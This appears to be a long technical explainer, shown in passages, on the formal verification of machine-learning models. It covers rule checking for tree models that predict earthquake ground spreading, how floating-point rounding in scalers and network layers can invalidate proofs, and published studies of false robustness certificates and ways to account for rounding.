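SMLP's solvers can use exact arithmetic, which avoids accumulated rounding errors in the proof but limits the size of the models. In 2024, Brauße and colleagues were still working on connecting faster, specialised verifiers. The model only approximates the circuit it was trained on. SMLP can collect more measurements and retrain the model in the regions that matter for the property, but the proof still applies only to the model.

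### Physical rules for tree models

Ordinary decision trees don't need scaled inputs, so engineers can train and verify them in the original units. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* did this for models that predict where the ground will slide sideways in an earthquake. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. At 42% of them, the ground moved by more than 0.3 metres, which counts as spreading. The models use the depth of the groundwater, the slope, the strength of shaking and the distance to the nearest free face, an open edge such as a riverbank. The study checked four rules:

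- A: if the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, predict no spreading.
- B: stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk, other things equal.
- C: if the site is more than 2.5 km from a free face and the shaking is below 0.35 g, predict no spreading.
- D: the same as C, but only for ground with a slope below 0.1%.

Rule D follows from rule C. The study included D to test whether models that fail C also fail in the flattest places, where spreading is least plausible.

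The models add up the outputs of many trees and predict spreading if the total is positive. The study translated every tree into nested if-then-else statements and used the solver Z3 to search for an input that breaks the rule. A simplified example from the study has two trees. For groundwater deeper than 5 metres, one tree gives −0.1 or 0.05, depending on the shaking, and the other gives 0.2 or −0.3, depending on the distance to a free face. Strong shaking close to a free face gives 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25, so the model predicts spreading and breaks rule A. The real XGBoost model has 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total, and Z3 found a violation of each of the four rules within a second.

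Rule B compares two inputs, and the solver needed 480 seconds to prove it directly for a constrained XGBoost model. The study found a quicker method, which is to check each tree separately. If no tree's output falls as shaking increases, neither does the sum. Checking all 100 trees this way took 0.6 seconds. A failed check doesn't refute the rule, because a fall in one tree may be offset by a rise in another.

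The study compared XGBoost with explainable boosting machines, which sum the values from a curve for each feature and a table for each pair of features. It then retrained both with monotonicity constraints.

| Model | Constraints in training | Accuracy | Rules proved | Rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | none | 82.5% | none | A, B, C, D |
| XGBoost | groundwater, distance, shaking | 69.3% | B | A, C, D |
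| Explainable boosting | none | 80.1% | none | A, B, C, D |
| Explainable boosting | shaking | 70.5% | B | A, C, D |
| Explainable boosting | all four features | 67.2% | B, C, D | A |

Constraints lowered XGBoost's accuracy by 13.2 percentage points and the fully constrained boosting machine's by 12.9. That machine came close to satisfying every rule. Its counterexample to rule A has groundwater at 5.003 metres and a predicted probability of 50.3%. Monotonicity can make the risk fall as the groundwater gets deeper, without ensuring that it drops below 50% by a particular depth.

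As a baseline, a model that always predicts no spreading satisfies all four rules and is right at about 58% of the sites. The study's most compliant model is only about nine points more accurate. According to the study, none of its 33 models combined full compliance with an accuracy above 80%. However, it tested most of them only on rule B, using 120 sampled combinations of the other features, so the evidence of a trade-off is strongest for monotonicity in shaking.

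Some violations are serious. At a site with groundwater at 5.65 metres, the unconstrained XGBoost model gives a 91% probability of spreading. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature, ranks groundwater as the least important of the four features at that site. An engineer who relied on this explanation would see strong shaking and a steep slope, and might well accept the prediction.

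Other violations are tiny. The same model breaks rule C only in a strip between 2.500 and 2.505 km from a free face, on almost flat ground. A search over 1.6 billion evenly spaced points missed the strip, while the solver found a counterexample in 0.19 seconds. A strip 5 metres wide may have little practical importance, but a grid test that misses a violation can't show how small it is.

The rules as worded also cover more cases than the proof does. The study restricted shaking to between 0.33 and 0.57 g, roughly the range in the data, so it checked rule C only from 0.33 to 0.35 g. Only four of the training sites met the rule's conditions. An engineer would read the rule as covering a distant site shaken at 0.2 g, but the solver did not check inputs that low.

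## How do rounding and the scaling constants change the model's input?

The translations so far have treated (x − mean) / standard deviation as exact. A computer rounds when it stores x and the two constants, and again when it subtracts and divides, so the model receives a different number from the one in the proof. The difference is usually negligible, but it can be large for a feature whose values lie far from zero and vary little.

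### The error in one standardised value

The unit roundoff u of a floating-point format is the largest relative error from rounding a number to the nearest value in the format. A format with p binary digits has u = 2⁻ᵖ. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) gives p as 24 for float32 and 53 for float64, so u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ respectively.

Storing x thus causes an error of up to u·|x| in raw units, a bound that *Accuracy and Stability Chapter 2* proves for any number within the format's range. Dividing by the standard deviation σ turns this into an error of up to u·|x|/σ in the model input. Storing the mean m adds up to u·|m|/σ. Storing σ, subtracting and dividing each add a relative error of at most u to the result z. If we ignore terms in u², which are far smaller, the scaler's total error is at most

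u(|x| + |m|)/σ + 3u|z|

For the pump that vibrates at 4.5 mm/s, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, this comes to about 0.0000005 in float32. The second term is small for ordinary values of z, but the first can be large because it grows with the size of the raw numbers relative to their spread.

### A pressure reading

Suppose a model monitors a chamber whose pressure had a mean of 101,325 pascals and a standard deviation of 0.05 pascals in the training data. *What Is Floating-Point Arithmetic?* (Higham, 2020) explains that the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers doubles at every power of 2. Between 65,536 and 131,072, the float32 gap is 1/128 of a pascal. Storing a reading can therefore move it by up to half a gap, or 0.0039 pascals, which is 0.078 standard deviations. The general bound u·|x|/σ gives 0.12. It is looser because it grows with |x|, while the gap stays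 the same until the next power of 2.

Rounding the mean can cause as much error as rounding the reading. If the true mean is 101,325.003, float32 stores it as 101,325, which makes every model input 0.06 too high. In the worst case, the two rounding errors together change the input by about 0.16.

The subtraction is exact here. The stored reading and the stored mean are both multiples of 1/128, so their difference is too, and a rule from Boldo and colleagues implies that float32 can hold every multiple of 1/128 up to 131,072. Subtracting removes the large part that the two numbers share but leaves the storage error at its full size.

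With a mean of exactly 101,325, the model input can change only in steps of (1/128)/0.05, or about 0.156, so it has 25 possible values between −2 and 2. A certificate with a radius of 0.1 standard deviations covers pressure changes of up to 0.005 pascals. This is less than the 1/128-pascal gap between stored readings, so a certificate around one stored reading covers no others.

Converting the reading to float64 afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits. The program has to subtract the mean in float64 and convert only the small difference to float32. The error from storing the reading then falls to about 10⁻¹⁰ standard deviations. Alternatively, the sensor can record only the difference from 101,325.

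Which of these happens can depend on the data's format. In scikit-learn's *sklearn/preprocessing/_data.py*, the standard scaler converts its mean and standard deviation to the format of the data before using them. If someone fits the scaler on float64 data and later gives it float32 readings, it also rounds the mean to float32.

### Overflow and very short formats

Neural networks often use 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. The standard format, float16, has 11 binary digits of precision. Another format, bfloat16, has only 8 but covers roughly the same range as float32. The table shows how each format changes the pressure reading.

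| Format | Gap near 101,325 pascals | Largest storage error, in standard deviations of 0.05 pascals |
|---|---|---|
| float64 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| float32 | 0.0078 | 0.078 |
| bfloat16 | 512 | 5,120 |
| float16 | out of range | infinite |

In bfloat16, every pressure between 101,120 and 101,632 pascals rounds to 101,376. The model input for all of them is then zero if the program also stores the mean in bfloat16, or 51/0.05 = 1,020 if it keeps the mean in float64, and both look like valid numbers.

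Float16 can't hold anything much above 65,500, so the reading overflows to infinity. If the mean overflows too, the subtraction gives infinity minus infinity, which is NaN ("not a number"). Scikit-learn's scaler rejects infinite inputs but treats NaN as a missing value and passes it on. Testing whether NaN is above zero returns false, so a pipeline that inspects a machine only if its score is above zero would silently skip this machine.

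Folding can create an overflow that the original pipeline didn't have. If the scaler works in float64, it converts an income of $140,000 to a standardised value of 4.5, which fits easily in float16. The folded loan model takes the $140,000 directly, and in float16 that income becomes infinite. The score becomes infinite too, so the model approves the loan whatever the applicant's age.

### Dividing or multiplying by the reciprocal

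Multiplying by 1/σ is usually faster than dividing by σ, and in real arithmetic it gives the same result. In floating point the results can differ, because the program rounds the reciprocal and then rounds the product. For example, 49/49 is exactly 1 in float64, but 49 × (1/49) gives 0.9999999999999999. The two methods always agree if σ is a power of 2, barring overflow and underflow, because its reciprocal is then exact.

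The ONNX scaling operation multiplies by 1/σ instead of dividing by σ, and it stores its constants in float32. A newer converter, yobx, writes a subtraction and a division instead. Scikit-learn's standard scaler uses both methods. It divides ordinary tables by σ but multiplies sparse ones, which store only the non-zero entries, by 1/σ. The same fitted constants can therefore give different model inputs depending on how the program stores the table.

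Two demonstrations with sklearn-onnx, the usual converter from scikit-learn to ONNX, show how much this can change a pipeline's predictions, though both were built to fail. The first, mentioned earlier, used 10,000 artificial records with ten features, which were multiplied by factors from π to 512π and then truncated to whole numbers. The pipeline trained on these records was a standard scaler followed by a regression tree with up to ten levels, which predicts a number by sending each record to a leaf. The exported pipeline's predictions differed from the original's by up to 322.39.

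The repaired pipeline converts the input to float64, divides by σ instead of multiplying by the reciprocal, and converts the result to float32 just before the tree. After this pipeline was retrained and exported, the largest difference was about 0.00003.

The second demonstration, ONNX's *Issues when switching to float*, uses similar data with factors from 1 to 512. The largest difference was 191.14. Converting the scaler's output to float32 in the original pipeline left this figure unchanged, because the two scalers still computed in different formats. The full repair reduced it to about 0.00002. An earlier run gave 70.40 before the repair. The data are random, so these figures can't be used to estimate the error in a real application.

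The repairs changed the division and the precision together, so the demonstrations don't show how much each contributed. The repairs also involved retraining the tree, so anyone who had already verified the old pipeline would have to verify the new one. The tiny differences that remain are harmless. In the second demonstration the largest relative difference was 5.7 × 10⁻⁸, just under the unit roundoff of float32, as expected if every record reached the same leaf in both versions and only the number stored at the leaf was rounded.

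### Why trees jump and continuous models drift

If a model has a Lipschitz constant K, an input error dx changes its output by at most K·dx. This is essentially ONNX's explanation of why float32 exports are usually safe. In a typical example from yobx's *Float32 vs Float64*, a linear model was trained on 200 records, and its float32 export's predictions differed from the original's by at most 0.000016, on values as large as tens of units.

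A regression tree has no such bound. Its output is constant between thresholds and jumps from one leaf's value to another's at a threshold. An error in the last digit of the input therefore leaves the output unchanged unless it moves the input across a threshold, in which case the output changes by the whole difference between two leaves.

Whole-number features make such jumps more likely. Scikit-learn places a threshold halfway between two neighbouring values in the training data that reach the node. If those values are 100 and 102, the threshold corresponds to 101, and a new record with the value 101 falls exactly on it. The last digit of the scaler's result determines which branch the record takes. *Discrepencies with ONNX* reports a difference of 133.64 in a similar pipeline. The difference disappeared when the features were no longer whole numbers, when the scaler was removed, or when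 the tree had four levels instead of five.

Thresholds need rounding as well, and the direction of rounding can change the result of a comparison. *Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* explains that scikit-learn compares a float32 input with a float64 threshold, while the ONNX operation needs both in the same format. In a test on pairs of numbers very close to 1, rounding the thresholds to the nearest float32 value changed the outcome of 5.75% of comparisons, while rounding them down changed none. Rounding down works because it gives the largest float32 number that doesn't exceed the original threshold, so a float32 input is at or below the rounded threshold exactly when it is at or below the original.

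A scaler can be folded into a tree without any rounding discrepancy. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so a larger raw value never gives a smaller computed z. For each threshold t, a program can therefore use binary search to find the largest raw value whose computed z is at most t. The formula mean + t × σ only approximates this value. If the folded tree uses the exact value as its threshold, it sends every record the same way as the original pipeline.

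### Folded and unfolded pipelines round differently

A network's first layer has no thresholds to adjust in this way. As shown earlier, folding doesn't change the loan score in real arithmetic:

z_income + 2·z_age = 0.00005 × income + 0.2 × age − 10.5

An applicant aged 47 with an income of $22,000 has an exact score of zero. The unfolded pipeline computes standardised values of −1.4 and 0.7. Float32 rounds both, but doubling the rounded 0.7 gives exactly the rounded 1.4, so the computed score is also zero and the bank refuses the loan.

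Float32 can't represent 0.00005 or 0.2 exactly either. In the folded model, the income term is about 1.10000002 and the age term is about 9.4000006. Their sum rounds to about 10.500001, and subtracting 10.5 leaves a score of about 0.000001. The folded model approves the loan because this score is above zero.

The same folded file can also give different decisions on different machines. Many processors have an instruction called fused multiply-add, which Boldo and colleagues define as computing a product and a sum with only one rounding at the end. If the program uses it to add the age term to the rounded income term, the sum rounds to exactly 10.5 and the bank refuses the loan again.

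The discrepancy is tiny, about the same as the effect of an extra two cents of income on the score. But the unfolded float32 program refuses this applicant and the folded one does not, so a proof of the refusal holds only for the unfolded program. A proof about one version applies to the other only if the score stays further from zero than the two versions' scores can differ, or if someone proves separately that the versions always agree.

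For the chamber, the difference is much larger. Folding its scaler gives 20x − 2,026,500. At a pressure of 101,325 + 1/128, the unfolded scaler returns 0.156. In the folded version, 20x is 2,026,500.15625, but float32 values of that size are 1/8 apart, so the product rounds to 2,026,500.125 and the scaler returns 0.125. Scikit-learn's min-max scaler also uses the folded order, multiplying by a stored scale and then adding a stored offset, although the usual formula subtracts the minimum first.

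### Features that hardly vary

If every training record has the same value for a feature, its standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. According to its documentation, scikit-learn's *StandardScaler* uses a scaling factor of 1 instead. Suppose a valve was at setting 3 in all the training data. The scaler subtracts 3 and divides by 1, so the model's input for that feature is zero throughout training. If someone later moves the valve to setting 7, the model receives 4, an input it was never trained on. A verifier has to use the same scaling factor of 1.

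Rounding can hide a constant feature. The computed variance of a constant column may come out as a tiny positive number instead of zero, and dividing by its square root then produces enormous values. Scikit-learn's *Version 1.0*, a list of changes, records a fix that makes the scalers detect such columns. The current code treats a feature as constant if

variance ≤ n·ε·variance + (n·mean·ε)²

where n is the number of records and ε is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the gap between 1 and the next float64 number. For a million pressure readings with a mean of 101,325, this replaces any standard deviation below about 0.00002 pascals with 1.

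The rule itself creates a jump in the scaling factor. With a standard deviation of 0.00003 pascals, a change of 0.05 pascals moves the model input by about 1,700. With a standard deviation of 0.00002 pascals, the scaler uses a factor of 1, and the same change moves the input by 0.05. Because the formula includes n, adding training records can move a feature from one case to the other. A specification should therefore copy the factor that the scaler stores as `scale_`, rather than compute a standard deviation from the data or take the square root of the stored variance.

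The rule also doesn't protect the chamber. The limit is based on the precision of float64, so the chamber's standard deviation of 0.05 is thousands of times above it, and the scaler keeps 0.05. The problem arises only when readings arrive in float32.

The library's one-step function scale() handles such columns differently. It checks whether the rescaled column has a mean near zero. If it doesn't, the function warns the user that the standard deviation is probably very close to zero and subtracts the mean again. StandardScaler doesn't do this when it transforms data, so the two can return different numbers for the same table.

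Library upgrades can also change the rounding. Scikit-learn's *Version 1.8* (2025) extended StandardScaler to accept arrays from other numerical libraries, and yobx notes fewer discrepancies after export from that version on. Anyone who has bounded the scaler's error should therefore recheck the bound after an upgrade.

### Rounding the verified bounds outward

Translating a requirement into model units also involves rounding, often to the few decimals typed into a query. Suppose a rule covers pumps that vibrate at 4 to 5 mm/s. With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the standardised limits are 0.666… and 1.333…. Rounding these to the nearest fourth decimal gives 0.6667 and 1.3333, which leaves out readings between 4 and 4.00005 mm/s and between 4.99995 and 5 mm/s. The lower limit must be rounded down to 0.6666 and the upper limit up to 1.3334 so that the verified set contains every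 input the rule covers.

Conditions on the output should instead be rounded to make them stricter, so that a proof establishes at least the original requirement. In the ACAS Xu rule, a score limit of 1,500 becomes about 3.9911256 in the network's units. Rounding to the nearest five decimals gives 3.99113, but a proof with that limit would allow scores up to about 1,500.002, so the query should use 3.99112.

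### Enlarging the verified set by the scaler's error

A practical remedy for the scaler's rounding is to bound its error for each feature and enlarge the verified set by that amount. If a requirement covers raw values from a to b, and E is the largest error the scaler can make on that interval, the verifier should check

(a − m)/σ − E ≤ z ≤ (b − m)/σ + E

with the lower limit rounded down and the upper limit rounded up. Every number the deployed scaler can produce then lies in the verified set, and the transfer rule applies to the computed model inputs as well as the exact ones.

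For the loan model, rounding widens the input range negligibly. Float32 stores whole-dollar incomes up to about $16.8 million and whole-year ages exactly, so the only errors come from the scaling constants and the arithmetic. Widening the standardised range by 0.000002 at each end is more than enough for applicants within five standard deviations of the mean. For the chamber, pressures from 101,324.9 to 101,325.1 become standardised inputs from −2 to 2 in exact arithmetic. The combined error of 0.16 widens this range by 8%, to between −2.16 and 2.16. If the verifier then finds a counterexample near the edge, subtracting in float64 may be better than retraining the model.

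If the deployed code and its number format are fixed, running the scaler on the two ends of the input range gives a tighter range. Because rounding preserves order, every input between the ends produces an output between the two results. For the chamber, with a mean of exactly 101,325, this gives about −2.03 to 2.03, or −2.04 to 2.04 rounded outward. This range is valid only for the code that produced it, so an exported version that multiplies by the reciprocal needs a separate run.

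Some requirements mention the raw value again in the condition on the output, as the rule for the car's controller does with its sensor readings. Enlarging the input range isn't enough for these, because the verifier would still assume that each z matches its reading exactly. One can instead keep the scaler as a separate constraint and replace its equation with

−σE ≤ σz − (x − m) ≤ σE

This allows the solver to choose any z within E of the exact value. Both inequalities are linear.

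With a folded network there is no separate model input to adjust, and the scaler's rounding becomes part of the rounding inside the network.

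## Does a proof over real numbers hold for the network as it runs in floating point?

A proof over real numbers doesn't automatically hold for the network in floating point, because every layer rounds its sums and products. It still holds if the property is satisfied by a margin that exceeds the largest error rounding can cause, but most verifiers don't check this.

Rounding is the best-studied cause of the implementation gap between the verified model and the program that runs, but Cordeiro and colleagues list others. An ONNX file doesn't fix the order in which a layer adds its products. The software that runs the file may switch between convolution algorithms, or fuse two layers into one to save time. Functions such as tanh come from mathematical libraries, which round their results differently.

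Rounding can make a certificate false in two ways. The verifier may round its bounds in the wrong direction. The deployed network also rounds, so its output differs from the real-number output that the verifier bounded. A verifier that computes with exact fractions avoids the first error but not the second.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact real-number output, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce.

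Suppose a neuron adds 100,000,000, 3 and −100,000,000, and the network raises an alarm if the sum is above 1. The exact sum is 3. Float32 numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so a program that adds from left to right rounds 100,000,003 to 100,000,000 and ends with 0. A program that adds the two large numbers first ends with 3, so the order of the additions determines whether the network raises the alarm.

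Suppose a verifier computes intervals in float64, rounding each lower end down and each upper end up. It gets exactly 3 and certifies the alarm. The certificate is correct for the real-number network but wrong for the float32 program that adds from left to right. Float32 intervals computed in that program's order would range from 0 to 8, which contains both results. In the other order, even float32 intervals give exactly 3, so a verifier must match the program's order of addition as well as its precision.

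Alternatively, it can use a bound that covers every order of addition. The error in a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1)·u times the sum of their magnitudes, where u is the unit roundoff. Here the bound is 2 × 0.00000006 × 200 million, or about 24, so the computed sum lies between −21 and 27. This range is too wide to certify the alarm.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity drew the distinction between theoretical and practical soundness in 2025. They tested ten verifier configurations, and none was sound across all the precisions and orders of operation. A single failure is enough to refute soundness, so this result doesn't show how often ordinary networks are affected. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, cites their work as evidence that a mismatch between the assumed and actual arithmetic undermines any verifier. Tsao and Talbot,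 in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, also see a "significant gap" between soundness in theory and in implementation.

Rounding can break a property even when there is no long sum to reorder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of S-shaped functions called sigmoids because it takes less computation. In real arithmetic, SoftSign never falls as x rises. In float32, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input rounds the denominator up, so it grows proportionally more than the numerator. A risk score proved never to fall with age could therefore fall by a few hundred-millionths when the program runs.

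### Early counterexamples

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for false certificates from MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses integer programming. They dimmed test images until the verifier only just certified them, then looked for a nearby image that the program classified differently. They repeated the search for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

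Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, a verifier with looser bounds, on the handwritten digits. It certified 29 of the 32 original images and none of the dimmed ones, so it gave no false certificates for the dimmed images. Its bounds happened to be loose enough to cover the rounding error, but they also constructed networks for which CROWN's certificates were false. This was partly because verifiers often merge layers to save time, using the same algebra as folding, while the deployed program computes the layers separately.

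In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) studied the verifier's own rounding. A linear classifier with score w·x + b has an exact certified radius of |w·x + b|/‖w‖, but a computer may round this slightly upwards. Within the computed radius, they found inputs that changed the decision in over 50% of cases for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for linear support vector machines that read handwritten digits, and up to 15% for a neural network. They measured the distance between the original and changed inputs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. When they used a rigorous upper bound on the distance instead, the rates were lower but still above zero.

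Jin and colleagues recommend computing the radius with interval arithmetic and reporting the lower bound. Subtracting a small constant from the radius instead isn't sound, because the error depends on the number of features and operations. They found cases where even subtracting 0.1 was not enough.

Randomised smoothing has a different problem. It assumes that noisy copies of two similar inputs overlap heavily, so that the classifier's answers on one set also provide information about the other. But rounding leaves traces of the original number in each noisy copy, and with thousands of pixels the two sets can have almost no overlap. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, constructed a classifier with a certified radius of 1.26 and a counterexample at a distance of 0.8. They also published a corrected procedure, which adds almost no running time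 for inputs that take a limited set of values, such as 8-bit images.

### Do Lipschitz certificates have enough slack?

A Lipschitz certifier compares the margin, the winning class's lead over each other class, with the most that the lead can shrink. If L is a Lipschitz constant for that lead and ε is the perturbation radius, the test is

margin > L·ε

L usually overestimates how fast the lead can change, and this slack might absorb any rounding error. Murray tested whether it does, using a certifier he had developed with Tobler and Syeda. The certifier computes with exact fractions and has a formal correctness proof, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

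He used three float32 networks, which classify handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). He searched close to the decision boundaries and found false certificates for all three, stopping at 30 for each. The certificates' radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. When he ran the same networks in float64, the radii were below 10⁻¹⁴. In float16 they ranged from about 0.0004 to 0.009, and the upper end is about 6% of the standard radius for CIFAR-10.

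Murray then searched the test images for false certificates at the standard radii (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10). He restricted the search to images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values and found none. Most test images passed the certifier's test by a margin far larger than any possible rounding error. The search was incomplete, so it doesn't prove that no false certificates exist.

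Finally, he altered the networks to make their rounding errors much larger while leaving their real-arithmetic behaviour almost unchanged. The altered MNIST network classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the standard radius, and the search refuted 24 of them. It refuted 204 certificates for the altered clothing network and 370 (7.9%) for the altered CIFAR-10 network. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

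The original and altered networks have the same Lipschitz constants and nearly the same margins, so a certifier that assumes real arithmetic can't distinguish them.

### Adding rounding to the margin test

Rounding can make the output jump by a fixed amount between two almost identical inputs, so no useful Lipschitz constant describes the program, and choosing a larger one wouldn't help. Murray keeps the constant for the real-number network and bounds the rounding separately.

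His proof compares the program's output at the original input x with its output at any other input x′ within ε. At x, the computed margin may exceed the real one by up to E₁. Moving from x to x′ can reduce the real margin by up to L·ε. At x′, the computed margin may be lower than the real one by up to E₂. The program therefore gives both inputs the same class if

computed margin − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

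for every competing class.

Suppose the winning class leads by 0.5, L is 1.2 and ε is 0.3. The ordinary test passes because L·ε is 0.36, which is less than the lead. The new test also subtracts E₁ and E₂. If they are 0.05 each, the result is 0.5 − 0.36 − 0.1 = 0.04, and the input still passes. If they are 0.1 each, the result is −0.06, and the certifier rejects the input even though it may be robust.

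To find E₁ and E₂, Murray bounds the difference between the computed and the real values layer by layer. Let D be the largest possible difference at the start of a layer, and r the largest possible length of the real vector there. Leaving out small terms for the biases and for numbers close to zero, the difference after the layer is at most about

s·D + (n + 1)·u·s′·r

where n is the number of inputs to the layer, s is the most that the weight matrix can stretch a vector, and s′ is the same figure with every weight made positive. The first term carries the old error forward and the second adds the layer's own rounding. ReLU adds nothing, because it needs no rounding and never enlarges a difference. D starts at zero, since the network receives its input as float32 numbers.

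The bound holds for any order of additions, so it avoids the problem in the alarm example. A separate check at each layer rules out overflow. With 784 inputs, the factor (n + 1)·u is about 0.00005 in float32 but 0.38 in float16. In Murray's experiments, the test certified nothing in float16.

The guarantee still assumes that the program rounds the result of each operation to the nearest floating-point value and keeps very small numbers. Murray found that TensorFlow, a widely used library, replaces the smallest float32 numbers with zero. He extended the bound by hand to cover this, with negligible penalty. The theory still doesn't cover fused operations or special hardware. The proof assistant Rocq checked the main theory, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

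### What the extra term costs

The table gives the share of test inputs that Murray's certifier accepted.

| Network | Radius | Assuming real arithmetic | Allowing for float32 | Allowing for float32, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 0.1, in standardised units | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

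For the last column, he also ran each network in float64 before deployment. This let him measure how far the float32 values at x differ from much more accurate ones, and how large the values in each layer are. He used these measurements in place of some of the worst-case assumptions, and the result is still a proof.

CIFAR-10 lost 27 percentage points without the measurements, while a network for handwritten characters with the same hidden layers lost only 1.16. The difference comes mainly from the inputs rather than network size. The rounding bound grows with the length of the input vector, while L·ε grows with the radius. The input vector is about 207 times as long as the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times as long for the handwritten characters.

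Folding a scaler into the network therefore makes the rounding term in Murray's test much larger. The loan applicant aged 40 with an income of $58,000 has a standardised input of length 0.4, and the unfolded weights (1, 2) have length 2.236. With two inputs, the rounding term is 3u × 2.236 × 0.4, or about 0.00000016. The folded model has weights of length 0.2 and an input of length 58,000, so its term is about 0.002, roughly 13,000 times larger. The folded model's actual error in the earlier example was only about a millionth. The bound is loose because it multiplies the length of the weights by the length of the input, which doesn't account for the tiny weight on income, the largest feature.

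### The radius for HIGGS

HIGGS is a particle-physics benchmark with 28 continuous features. Murray standardised them with the means and standard deviations of the training data, so the radius of 0.1 is a Euclidean distance in standardised units. One feature can change by up to 0.1 standard deviations if the others stay fixed, but by only about 0.019 if all 28 change equally.

The certified share therefore does not directly measure robustness to errors in the original measurements. That would require using the 28 standard deviations to convert the ball into an ellipsoid, then judging whether a physicist should expect errors of that shape.

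The proof also starts from the scaler's output, so it doesn't cover the scaler's rounding error. If that error is at most E for each feature, it can increase the distance between two records by up to 2√28·E, or about 10.6E. Subtracting this amount from the radius would extend the guarantee to the scaler.

### Other ways to account for rounding

ERAN, the verifier that Casadio and colleagues used on sentences, can include the network's rounding in its layer-by-layer bounds. Murray ran its GPU version on five image networks. In float64, neither ERAN nor his own certifier lost any certificates to rounding. In float32, ERAN's standard version certified almost nothing on four of the networks. He then modified that version to use more precise arithmetic and to allow for less rounding error than soundness requires.

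Even so, the modified version kept only 7.3% of its real-arithmetic result on CIFAR-10, where the result is the share of images both certified and correctly classified. It kept 99.6% on MNIST and between 1.3% and 70.0% on the other three networks. Murray's certifier, using the float64 measurements, kept 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and at least 98.3% on the rest. ERAN adds an allowance for rounding to every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the layers.

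All the networks were trained using methods designed for Lipschitz certificates, which favours Murray's method in the comparison. However, ERAN had the easier task of certifying only a box inside each of Murray's balls. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, while the modified ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU.

Integer programming can also include rounding, by giving the solver an interval for each rounded result. Murray cites one such verifier, FMIPVerify, which its developers tested on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Making the solver exact would not be enough because, as Jia and Rinard point out, its answer about the real-number network would apply only to a program that also computes exactly, and they knew of no deep-learning library that does.

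Verifying the C code is the most direct approach, because the code specifies the number formats and, mostly, the order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each verifier had 900 seconds of processor time per problem. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, so about one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. Replacing the standard library's versions of functions such as tanh with explicit code barely helped.

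The same study shows that real-arithmetic verifiers can report false alarms. It translated networks from the verifiers' annual contest into C and reran the known counterexamples. For 2 of the 208 properties with a reported violation, none of the counterexamples worked in the C program. It is easy to check a counterexample by rerunning it on the deployed program, but there is no equally easy way to check a certificate.

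Another option is to change the network so that the verifier and the program can use the same arithmetic. A fixed-point network stores numbers as whole multiples of a small step, such as 1/256, and computes with integers. Integer addition is exact unless it overflows, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. The program still rounds after multiplying, but by a fixed rule that a verifier can reproduce. Mistry, Saha and Biswas translate this arithmetic bit for bit into a mixed-integer linear program in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*.

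The proof then applies to the fixed-point network, which may classify some inputs differently from the original. For example, with a step of 1/256, the folded loan model's weight of 0.2 per year rounds to 51/256, or about 0.199, and its weight of 0.00005 per dollar rounds to zero. An engineer would have to rescale income first or use a much smaller step for the income weight.

### Does this matter for ordinary models?

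Voráček and Hein think that rounding is a minor problem for Lipschitz certificates. The networks have small Lipschitz constants by design, so errors of about 10⁻⁸ in each layer should stay small. Even for randomised smoothing, their corrected procedure gave almost the same certificates as the original on the ordinary classifiers they tested. Murray's search of test images supports this view, as does the work of Jia and Rinard, who found their false certificates only by dimming each image until it was barely robust.

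Jia and Rinard nevertheless conclude that a verifier that ignores rounding provides no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or networks. They also reject verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary as a fix, because the error is not guaranteed to be small.

The two positions largely concern different threats. A company that trains its own float32 network and worries about noisy sensors has little reason to fear a counterexample at a distance of 10⁻⁶. A company that buys a network can't rely on the reassuring evidence, because the supplier could have enlarged the rounding errors without changing the real-arithmetic certificates. That evidence is also weaker for shorter number formats, as the false certificates in float16 show.

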